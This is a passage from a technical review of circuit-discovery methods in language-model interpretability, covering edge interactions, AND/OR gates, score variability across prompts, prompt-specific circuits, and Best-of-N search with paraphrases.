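Pairwise interactions aren't enough either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the exact joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. Suppose any one of three edges is enough to keep L at 1. Corrupting one or two of them leaves L unchanged, so all the separate effects and pairwise interactions are 0, but corrupting all three changes L.

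GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges. Testing every pair on one query would take about 134 days at 22 milliseconds per pair, the time ACDC took per edge in GPT-2 Large. There are 5.7 trillion sets of three edges.

There are too many combinations to check them all, but that doesn't prove that finding the best circuit is hard. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls the search over combinations an "NP problem" because $N$ components have $2^N$ subsets, but says it can't fully prove this. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and it includes many easy problems. A purely additive network has just as many subsets, but we can find the set of a given number of edges with the highest L by sorting the edges by their individual effects.

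*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves results about a related problem, finding the smallest set of input features that fixes a network's output whatever values the other features take. In a perceptron, which adds up weighted features, ranking the features by importance solves the problem quickly. In multilayer networks, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. But checking even one candidate set in a multilayer network means confirming that no setting of the other features changes the output, whereas testing a query circuit against one corrupted query takes a single run.

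Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove that finding the smallest set of neurons whose deactivation ends a behaviour is PSPACE-hard. Their proof relies on networks that are hard to simulate, but a single pass through a transformer is not hard to simulate. So neither proof settles how hard it is to find a query circuit.

### Interactions between real heads

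The best measurements of interactions come from attention heads, mostly in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The IOI circuit has three name mover heads, which help copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that researchers found only by disabling the name movers.

When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the backups' direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A faithful circuit needs the name movers and may not need the backups, but the presence of the backups lowers the name movers' scores.

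Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To find backups, they measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. This method avoids testing every combination, but someone must first choose which heads to remove.

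Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact activation patching with values from a corrupted prompt, as a query circuit does. Their results for the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) show how misleading an exact score can be. Inserting the head's original output into the corrupted run raises L by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but inserting its corrupted output into the original run lowers L by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth.

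They then corrupted whole groups of heads. Corrupting the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered L by 4.75 on average, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the right answer while the circuit works, adding 1.44 to L, but they subtract 1.08 from L once the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting every head lowered L less than corrupting the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so the difference isn't just a product of averaging.

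The two studies disagree about some of the backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers work. The backup L10H2 does behave as expected, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are corrupted. In most of their tests, Gong and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. This is a more drastic change and may explain some of the difference.

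The choice of corrupted query also affects the size of the interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component's interaction with the rest of the model is limited by how much the component's output changes, how much the signals that bypass it change, and how curved the later computation is. They ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by patching in each direction. Without interactions, the two rankings would be identical. Their rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15.

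This suggests interactions could be a bigger problem on exam questions, where Wu and Barez replace the whole question stem, than on IOI, where they change one name. That would fit the much worse results on exam questions, but these correlations all come from short prompts with a fixed pattern.

### AND and OR gates in language models

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts edges into gates by comparing the results of patching in two directions. Noising puts corrupted values into the original run, and denoising puts original values into the corrupted run. Noising detects both edges of an AND gate but neither edge of an OR gate. Denoising detects both edges of an OR gate, because restoring either one is enough to raise L, but it misses the edges of an AND gate, because L doesn't rise unless both are restored. Both methods detect edges whose effects add up, which the paper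 calls ADDER edges.

The recovery method therefore builds one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising. It labels edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The sizes need to match because a much larger noising circuit would contain extra ADDER edges that the method would mislabel as AND.

To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the researchers corrupted one or both of two edges into the same node and measured the node's remaining effect on the output, using KL divergence:

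| Gate | Both edges intact | One edge corrupted | Both edges corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The almost perfect match between these results and the definitions is weaker confirmation than it looks. The method labels an edge OR partly because corrupting it alone has little effect, so the middle column largely repeats the labelling test.

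The researchers compared the gates that ACDC found with the known roles of heads in the IOI circuit. OR gates almost always receive edges from heads with the same role, which suggests that these gates link backup paths. For example, several induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, feed the same S-inhibition head, which turns attention away from that name. AND gates usually combine edges from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needs input from both a head that detects duplicate tokens and one that attends to the previous token.

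Combining noising and denoising also finds more of the backup paths. With 1,000-edge EAP circuits on IOI, the rest of the model still got 39% of prompts right after the researchers removed a noising circuit, but only 26% after they removed a combined one. With 5,000 edges, the figures were 29% and 9%. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones for ACDC and Edge Pruning (a method that learns which edges to keep). They were clearly more faithful for EAP, which is expected if EAP misses both edges of an OR gate.

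This complaint about EAP applies much less to EAP-IG, which Wu and Barez used. The combined version of EAP adds the gradient at the corrupted query to the gradient at the original one, and EAP-IG already averages gradients between those two points. In both the OR and AND networks, EAP-IG with many steps gives each edge a score of 0.5, half their joint effect of 1. This averaging makes EAP-IG a poor estimate of an edge's separate effect, but it also helps EAP-IG detect redundant edges. Real networks are less simple, but missed OR edges seem unlikely to be the main reason for EAP-IG's poor query circuits. A circuit with a limited edge budget can still include only one edge of an AND pair.

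Sorting edges into three gates leaves out some kinds of dependence. The paper's example is XOR, where exactly one of two inputs must be active. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another such dependence in head L10H7, which lowers L in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are corrupted. Whether this head is helpful or harmful therefore depends on the rest of the circuit.

### Searches that test edges together

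ACDC accounts for some interactions because it tests each edge in a model without the edges it has already removed. In the OR network, it removes the first edge it tests and keeps the other, which has become essential. In the AND network, it keeps both. However, it tests each edge only once, so a single pass can leave unnecessary edges behind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that repeating such passes until nothing changes produces a locally minimal circuit, one that would become unfaithful if any single component were removed.

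A locally minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary. If a circuit contains two unneeded edges with effects of 3 and −3, removing only one breaks the circuit's match with the full model, but removing both preserves it because their effects cancel. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, checked every subset of the circuits that were small enough. On IOI, five of the seven circuits checked contained a smaller faithful circuit.

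Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges at once. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues give each edge a mask that can take any value from 0 (outside the circuit) to 1 (inside it), so the edge can carry a blend of its original and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, while a penalty pushes the number of active edges towards a target. A threshold then turns each mask into 0 or 1.

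On IOI prompts with 30 different sentence patterns, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method to find an equally faithful circuit. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits of about 1,500 edges that matched the model's performance on a logic task. But the method finds only one of many solutions. In an OR gate, for example, the masks' starting values can determine which edge it keeps.

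*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a policy, a neural network that learns by trial and error which edges to remove. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges in GPT-2 Small that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step, it can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove every edge out of one node. When it removes several edges, it rescores the remaining ones after each choice, so it can avoid removing two edges that can each compensate for the loss of the other. The reward favours small circuits and heavily penalises those below a faithfulness target. Khadka trained one policy on twelve variants of three tasks, with 20 prompt pairs per variant, and tested it on seven new tasks.

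Khadka also ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same tasks, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. (Faithfulness here is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence from the model, divided by the divergence of an empty circuit.) The table gives the number of edges in each circuit, with the number of forward passes in brackets:

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
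| Year completion | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Two-option multiple choice | 217 (9,599) | 2,000 | 700 (2,551) |

EAP-IG needs no further passes once it has its scores. ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target on nine of the ten tasks, though on country capitals it never got above 0.72. MechRL's pass counts leave out about 600,000 training passes and roughly 40,000 more to adapt the policy to each new task, such as the syllogism and multiple-choice tasks here. MechRL is therefore a poor choice for finding the smallest circuit for one task, and Khadka does not claim that it saves computation overall.

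Any of these searches could run on a single query, but each could fit that query by accident. They all use KL divergence, which is harder to match by luck than L. Even so, once ACDC's earlier removals have shifted the output, ACDC may remove an important edge because removing it happens to shift the output back. That removal would be less likely to help on every prompt in a dataset.

The risk of overfitting is greatest for Edge Pruning, which would fit more than 32,000 masks to one prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues guarded against overfitting even with a dataset. They used 200 IOI prompts for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing, whereas earlier studies had tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them. Researchers could test a query circuit in a similar way if they had other prompts that the model answers through the same edges.

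A trained MechRL policy would not need to fit its weights to the new query. But the usual procedure runs the policy 16 times and keeps the most faithful result, which gives it 16 chances to match by luck. The policy would also start from single-query EAP-IG scores, which Wu and Barez found unreliable, and it could never recover an edge outside the top 3,000.

### How much of the failure comes from interactions

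MechRL provides evidence that rankings leave out edges a circuit needs. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits would be left out of an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, and removing them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks. But EAP-IG may have ranked these edges too low either because its estimates of their separate effects were wrong or because those effects poorly predict what the edges do together. The comparison with ACDC has the same ambiguity.

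The measurements on heads avoid estimation error and show that large interactions occur on individual prompts. Wu and Barez infer that these interactions caused the poor query circuits, but the measurements don't establish this, since those circuits consist of edges and were found with EAP-IG. How much of the failure is due to interactions is unknown, especially on exam questions.

In GPT-2 Small, researchers could measure the interactions directly. For a circuit $C$,

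$$L_{\text{circ}} = L_{\text{full}} - \sum_{e \notin C} a_e - I$$

where $I$ is the total interaction among the corrupted edges. With an exact score for every edge, one run of the circuit gives $I$ by subtraction. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* has already corrupted each of the model's 32,491 edges separately, using 200 examples per circuit, so doing it for one query is feasible. Those exact scores led to the same conclusions as EAP and EAP-IG about which circuits work on which tasks, but the tests covered datasets and didn't compare the methods' faithfulness directly.

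Edges in series would make $I$ large for almost any circuit, including good ones, so its size alone wouldn't identify the cause of a failure. A better experiment would start from the exact scores and compare the top 1,000 edges with 1,000 chosen by swapping edges in and out and testing the whole circuit after each swap. Because the scores are exact, estimation error couldn't explain any difference in faithfulness between the two sets. If the swapped set also stayed faithful after small, harmless edits to the query, accidental fitting to the original query would be unlikely too, and interactions or cancellation between edges would explain the difference.

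## Whether different prompts use different circuits

Estimation errors and interactions between edges could spoil a circuit even if the model were only ever given the Amy prompt. The remaining explanation Wu and Barez propose is that capability circuits do better because averaging over a dataset lowers the scores of edges that score highly on only one prompt. Whether that would help a query circuit depends on whether those high scores are mostly errors or the model really uses different edges for different prompts.

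### When averaging helps

Write the estimated score of edge $e$ on prompt $q$ as

$$\hat a_{e,q} = \mu_e + r_{e,q} + \varepsilon_{e,q}$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the edge's average true effect over all prompts of the task, $r_{e,q}$ is its true effect on this prompt minus that average, and $\varepsilon_{e,q}$ is the estimation error. Finding a capability circuit requires estimating only $\mu_e$, but finding a query circuit requires estimating $\mu_e + r_{e,q}$.

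Suppose that $r$ and $\varepsilon$ vary independently around zero, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If we average the scores from $n$ prompts, including $q$, and use the result as an estimate of the edge's true effect on $q$, the expected squared error is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_r^2 + \tfrac{1}{n}\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

For a single prompt this is just $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and for a large dataset it approaches $\sigma_r^2$. Averaging therefore helps the query exactly when the errors vary more than the real effects do. With an error variance of 4 and a real variance of 1, averaging over ten prompts cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 1.3. With the two variances swapped, it raises the error from 1 to 3.7. (An error that recurs on every prompt, like the underestimate for head L4H11, makes no difference to the comparison, because averaging leaves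 it unchanged.)

So there are two quantities to measure, and the real variance is the easier one, because activation patching has no estimation error.

### How much an edge's effect varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts, for IOI and for year completion. They summarised each edge by its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of its effect across prompts divided by the size of its mean effect:

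$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

The researchers often found edges with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) close to 0.5, which is what a mean effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would give. They conclude that an edge's importance depends heavily on the particular input and its corrupted version.

The size of an edge's effect can vary across prompts with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5 even if the model uses exactly the same circuit every time. Suppose the model handles two prompts identically but responds three times as strongly to one of them. An edge with an effect of 0.1 on the first prompt has an effect of 0.3 on the second, so its mean is 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.1, and its CV is 0.5. Every other edge's effect also triples, so the ranking of edges doesn't change. Dividing each prompt's scores by the model's total response to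 that prompt before computing the CV would remove this variation.

The CV can also be huge for an edge whose effect is completely predictable from the sentence pattern. If an edge adds 1 to L on every prompt with one pattern and subtracts 1 on every prompt with another, and the two patterns are about equally common, its mean is near zero and its CV has almost no upper limit. Neither problem makes the measurements wrong, but a CV alone doesn't show whether the mechanism changed or only its strength.

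For scores estimated by EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to approximation noise on top of the natural variation, which would be the situation where averaging helps most. But they also report that EAP's means and standard deviations are both generally lower than the exact ones, and independent noise added to the true effects would make the standard deviation higher. EAP seems to shrink the average effect more than the variation around it. For example, with invented numbers, an edge's exact scores might have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while its EAP scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The CV (the standard deviation divided by the mean) then rises from 0.5 to 1.2, although the scores are less spread out.

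This matters for Wu and Barez's argument because the high CV is not quite direct evidence that single-prompt scores are noisy. One could find $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ by subtracting the exact score from the estimated score on each prompt and measuring the variance of the difference. Méloux and colleagues have already done the compute-heavy part of that calculation for EAP. For EAP-IG, which Wu and Barez used, someone would still need to compute the estimates.

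### Circuits from resampled and reworded datasets

A dataset average is much steadier than any one score. Its standard error, relative to the mean, is the CV divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, that is 5% for an edge with a CV of 0.5 and 10% for an edge with a CV of 1. Errors of that size can change whether an edge near the cut-off is included in the circuit, but they don't affect edges far above it.

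Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by making 100 bootstrap copies of each dataset, running EAP-IG on each copy, and comparing the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts and drawing new ones from the tasks' generators. The averages cover GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The last column is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the model's.

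| What changed between circuits | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The Jaccard index understates how much two circuits overlap. Two circuits of equal size with an index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, so 0.561 means that they share 72% of their edges and 0.799 means 89%. For comparison, two random circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small would have an index of about 0.016.

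Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, for calling a circuit stable. Most of the circuits they list have fewer than 35 edges, so a change of two or three edges can decide whether a circuit passes. In a circuit of 20 edges, replacing two gives 0.82, which passes, while replacing three gives 0.74, which fails. GPT-2 Small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had a perfect index of 1.00 under resampling, but it consisted of a single edge.

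Oddly, rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. They didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences, so the two averages cover different tasks. But the gap is bigger across the five combinations of model and task that had both tests, with averages of about 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

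Many of the unstable circuits barely worked, which may explain their instability. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstrap copies disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with only 16% for the circuits from paraphrased datasets. Redrawing prompts from a dataset shouldn't make that much difference, so the original and paraphrased datasets probably differ in some other respect. Instability in a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour is weak evidence about whether the behaviour has one mechanism or several.

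Circuits can also differ when the prompts stay the same. On year completion in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and replaces values produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges with only three in common. Still, circuits for the same task seem to draw on a small shared set of edges. Across 330 circuits found for this task in GPT-2 Small while varying all the settings at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared, though just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

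### One circuit for each prompt

Averages over a dataset can't show whether individual prompts in it use different circuits. Wu and colleagues therefore used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for a task, spread over different templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, so that the circuits mostly worked. They then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

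For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random errors in the scores would not group circuits by sentence pattern, so this is much better evidence of a real difference than a high CV.

The split is less clean on year completion, where each template fixes a different decade for the starting year and the circuits change gradually from one template to the next. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, so the circuits being compared miss a good deal of the behaviour. In a set of small models trained on code, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index between 0.21 and 0.45, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits share many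 edges but also differ in many.

Wu and colleagues had hoped to find more overlap between templates in some of these code models, because training had forced most of their weights to zero, and a model with fewer connections might have to use the same circuit for every template. The overlap did rise as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

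They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since a task can have unlimited templates. Their own results are also consistent with a weaker conclusion. The agreement templates formed two groups, far fewer than the number of templates, and a new template might well join one of those groups instead of adding a third.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

A second method finds families of circuits on IOI too, and it gives some idea of what the difference between them consists of. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass, with no corrupted query. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the answer:

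1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the right name.
2. For each attention head among them, split the outputs of earlier components into signals. A signal is the part of one component's output that lies along one of the directions the head uses to decide where to attend. (These directions come from a singular value decomposition of the head's query and key weights.)
3. Use integrated gradients to score each signal's contribution to the head's attention weight, allowing for the fact that all the tokens compete for attention.
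4. Remove the highest-scoring signals one after another until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat the procedure for the heads further upstream that the trace has now reached.

The result differs from a query circuit. It shows why heads attended where they did, but it isn't required to reproduce L when everything else is disrupted. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLP blocks, so it doesn't show what caused a block to send an important signal. But because it needs only a single pass, tracing thousands of prompts is practical.

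Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, each with two orders for the names. The repeated name comes second in the opening clause in the ABBA order, as "Laura" does in the Amy prompt, and first in the BABA order. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by their Jaccard distance. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no visible difference within either. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits separated only weakly by name order, and several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

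The name mover L9H9 belongs to both of GPT-2's circuits, but the signals it receives at the final "to" differ markedly between them, with a negative cosine similarity. In one BABA prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden, where Jack gives a basketball to someone. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head L8H6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and L9H9 then attends to the match and copies "Kelly" to the output. This can't work for the Amy prompt because Amy is the first of the pair. In ABBA prompts, the corresponding signals have vaguer descriptions, to do with parallel structures that repeat an earlier element. Franco and colleagues caution that these descriptions are only suggestive because they were judged by a language model, but the difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

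An ordinary circuit cannot record this difference. If L8H6 feeds L9H9 on both kinds of prompt, both circuits contain the same edge, whatever signal it carries. Franco and colleagues found weaker grouping when they compared only nodes or only edges, without the signals. Two edge-level circuits can therefore overlap heavily even if their mechanisms differ.

They saw the same thing across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model, where IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, though this is based on only six language pairs.

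### Why paraphrasing looked harmless

Paraphrasing leaves 89% of a circuit's edges in place, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that wording and word order determine which circuit a model uses. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Méloux study for the observation that rephrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits, but in the published averages, paraphrasing has the mildest effect of the three changes.

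The results are compatible because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset use one mechanism and half use another. The average scores include both mechanisms, as do those of a paraphrased dataset with a similar mixture. The two dataset circuits can then be nearly identical even though no single prompt uses all of either. Comparing the prompts individually would reveal the two mechanisms.

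The choice of tasks adds to the contrast. The near-total split appeared in subject-verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. On IOI, GPT-2 Small is sensitive to the order of the names, so paraphrases that keep the order would leave most prompts in the same family. Circuit size may matter too. Circuits of 20 edges contain only the highest-scoring edges, which are the most likely to be common to every prompt, and Wu and colleagues compared far larger circuits.

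### Trying one prompt's circuit on another

Running one prompt's circuit on another prompt tests whether the two use the same mechanism more directly than measuring how much their circuits overlap. Wu and colleagues report one such swap between a sentence that begins "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one that begins "The teachers the parent". The first needs a verb that agrees with a distant subject, and the second needs one that agrees with the noun just before it. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.13. L is the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

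| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators… | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers… | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The senators' circuit reverses the answer on the teachers sentence, which Wu and colleagues present as a warning against steering a model by intervening on a circuit found from other prompts. The teachers circuit, however, still clearly favours the right verb on the senators sentence. The small overlap between the two circuits is the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

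*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a much larger test, though with one circuit per group of prompts rather than per prompt. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of content. In three models, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, made up of 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

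| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. This fraction mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Each prompt in this task lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved apart, so there is no obvious boundary between one mechanism and another.

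A failure in one direction is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a failure in both. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, as an algorithm for three people would include most of what is needed for two. Some of the 86 one-way pairs may also involve small shortfalls, since a shortfall only had to exceed sampling noise to count as a failure. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Their median Jaccard index was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap was almost useless for telling these last two outcomes apart.

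### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues against treating different circuits as different mechanisms. In its main task, a Pythia model receives a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to copy the word that came next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. They then used ACDC to find circuits for each band and for a control mixture, repeating the search three times with fresh prompts each time.

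Low-frequency circuits were larger in four of the five models, which suggested specialisation. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but only slightly. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands, so repeating the search changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the words did.

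The researchers then tested the edges that appeared for only one band. They started from the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. If the added edges were specialised, their own band should benefit most, but the other conditions gained 81–97% as much on average, depending on the model. The gains ranged from about 12 percentage points in the smallest model to 76 in the largest, so the edges mattered, yet only 1–2% of them appeared in all three searches. The model evidently has many interchangeable ways to complete the circuit, and each search finds one of them.

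A negative result like this could also come from a test that can't detect specialisation. To rule that out, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. They removed components to confirm that the two rules depended on different parts of the model. Their procedure correctly reported different circuits with different functions.

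These results don't contradict the findings about templates, because the prompts in the copying task all have the same layout. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but moving the answer from first place to second, or putting a clause between subject and verb, changes the problem the model must solve. The studies agree where their tasks are most similar, since sequence completion is also a copying task and is the only task in the table above where every transfer worked.

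Two query circuits can have different edges for three reasons: the model did something different, the edge scores had errors, or the model had several equivalent routes and the search picked one. Only running the circuits on each other's prompts can distinguish the first reason from the other two. A circuit could also fail to transfer because it was poor to begin with, so it first has to be faithful on its own prompt. Most single-query circuits for exam questions aren't, which makes it hard to say whether two such questions use different mechanisms.

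### What an average keeps and what it loses

Averaging removes errors that vary from prompt to prompt, but it can also hide a mixture of mechanisms completely. The researchers behind *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed this by mixing two tasks on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition, one for entity binding, and one for a dataset with equal parts of each. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on each task:

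| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% belong to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for entity binding, and 2% to neither. The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, which cannot be inferred from its high faithfulness. A capability circuit for IOI could be a similar mixture of the ABBA and BABA mechanisms, in which case some of its edges would not contribute to the answer "Amy".

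The circuit could include both mechanisms because 5% of this model is about 80,000 edges. When the circuit is limited to far fewer edges, the rarer mechanism is left out because edges are ranked by their average effect. An edge with an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.2 on every prompt. The edges that remain are the ones that matter a little on every prompt, and they may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani's controls suggest this, since removing a task's own circuit did scarcely more damage than removing another task's circuit. A component can appear consistently across prompts because every answer needs it, so consistency doesn't guarantee a specific explanation.

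The obvious compromise is to average only over prompts that share the query's mechanism. In the formula for the expected error, this keeps the part of $r_{e,q}$ that the whole family has in common and loses only the part specific to the query. But it is hard to know which prompts belong to the family. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes grouping prompts by their patterns of edge scores before averaging. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 Small, this gave seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups, and for four of these pairs the new circuits each worked on a different variant. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than a random division. The method also groups prompts using single-prompt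 edge scores, whose reliability is in question.

Grouping prompts by sentence pattern avoids that circularity, but the right pattern depends on the model. In GPT-2 Small, name order decides the family, so rewriting the Amy prompt to begin "While Amy and Laura were having a snack" should keep it in the same family. Putting Laura's name first would change the family, although a human reader would call it the same question. In Pythia-160M, wording decides the family, so even the first rewrite may change it. Wu and Barez got no benefit from averaging a query's scores with those of its paraphrases, as one would expect if the paraphrases added about as much real variation as they removed noise.

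## Searching for a faithful circuit with paraphrases

Averaging a query's edge scores with those of its paraphrases doesn't help, but Wu and Barez found another use for paraphrases. They took an IOI query for which EAP-IG had failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small and built circuits from other IOI queries chosen at random. Some of these circuits were small and still reproduced the model's answer to the original query. This led to Best-of-N (BoN) sampling, a search method that builds several circuits and keeps the one that works best.

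### One winner from ten candidates

BoN starts with a query, its corrupted version and an edge budget:

1. Write $p$ paraphrases of the query (nine in the main experiments).
2. Score every edge with EAP-IG on the query and again on each paraphrase, which gives $p + 1$ rankings.
3. Build a circuit from the top edges of each ranking.
4. Run all $p + 1$ circuits on the original query and keep the one with the highest NDF.

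A circuit is only a list of edges, so one found from a sentence about Paul and Ruth can run on the Amy prompt, with the usual Nicholas values on all the other edges. (The N in the method's name counts candidate circuits, not edges.)

Wu and Barez compare the search to a lottery. They argue that the scores from one query can roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, but are too imprecise to pick a set that works. A paraphrase gives a slightly different ranking, so its circuit is another chance to find such a set. BoN doesn't make any edge score more accurate, and it accounts for interactions between edges only in the last step, when it tests whole circuits.

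What counts as a paraphrase depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Queries | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,000 | nine other IOI queries, chosen at random |
| Addition and multiplication | 500 each | the same numbers in a different order |
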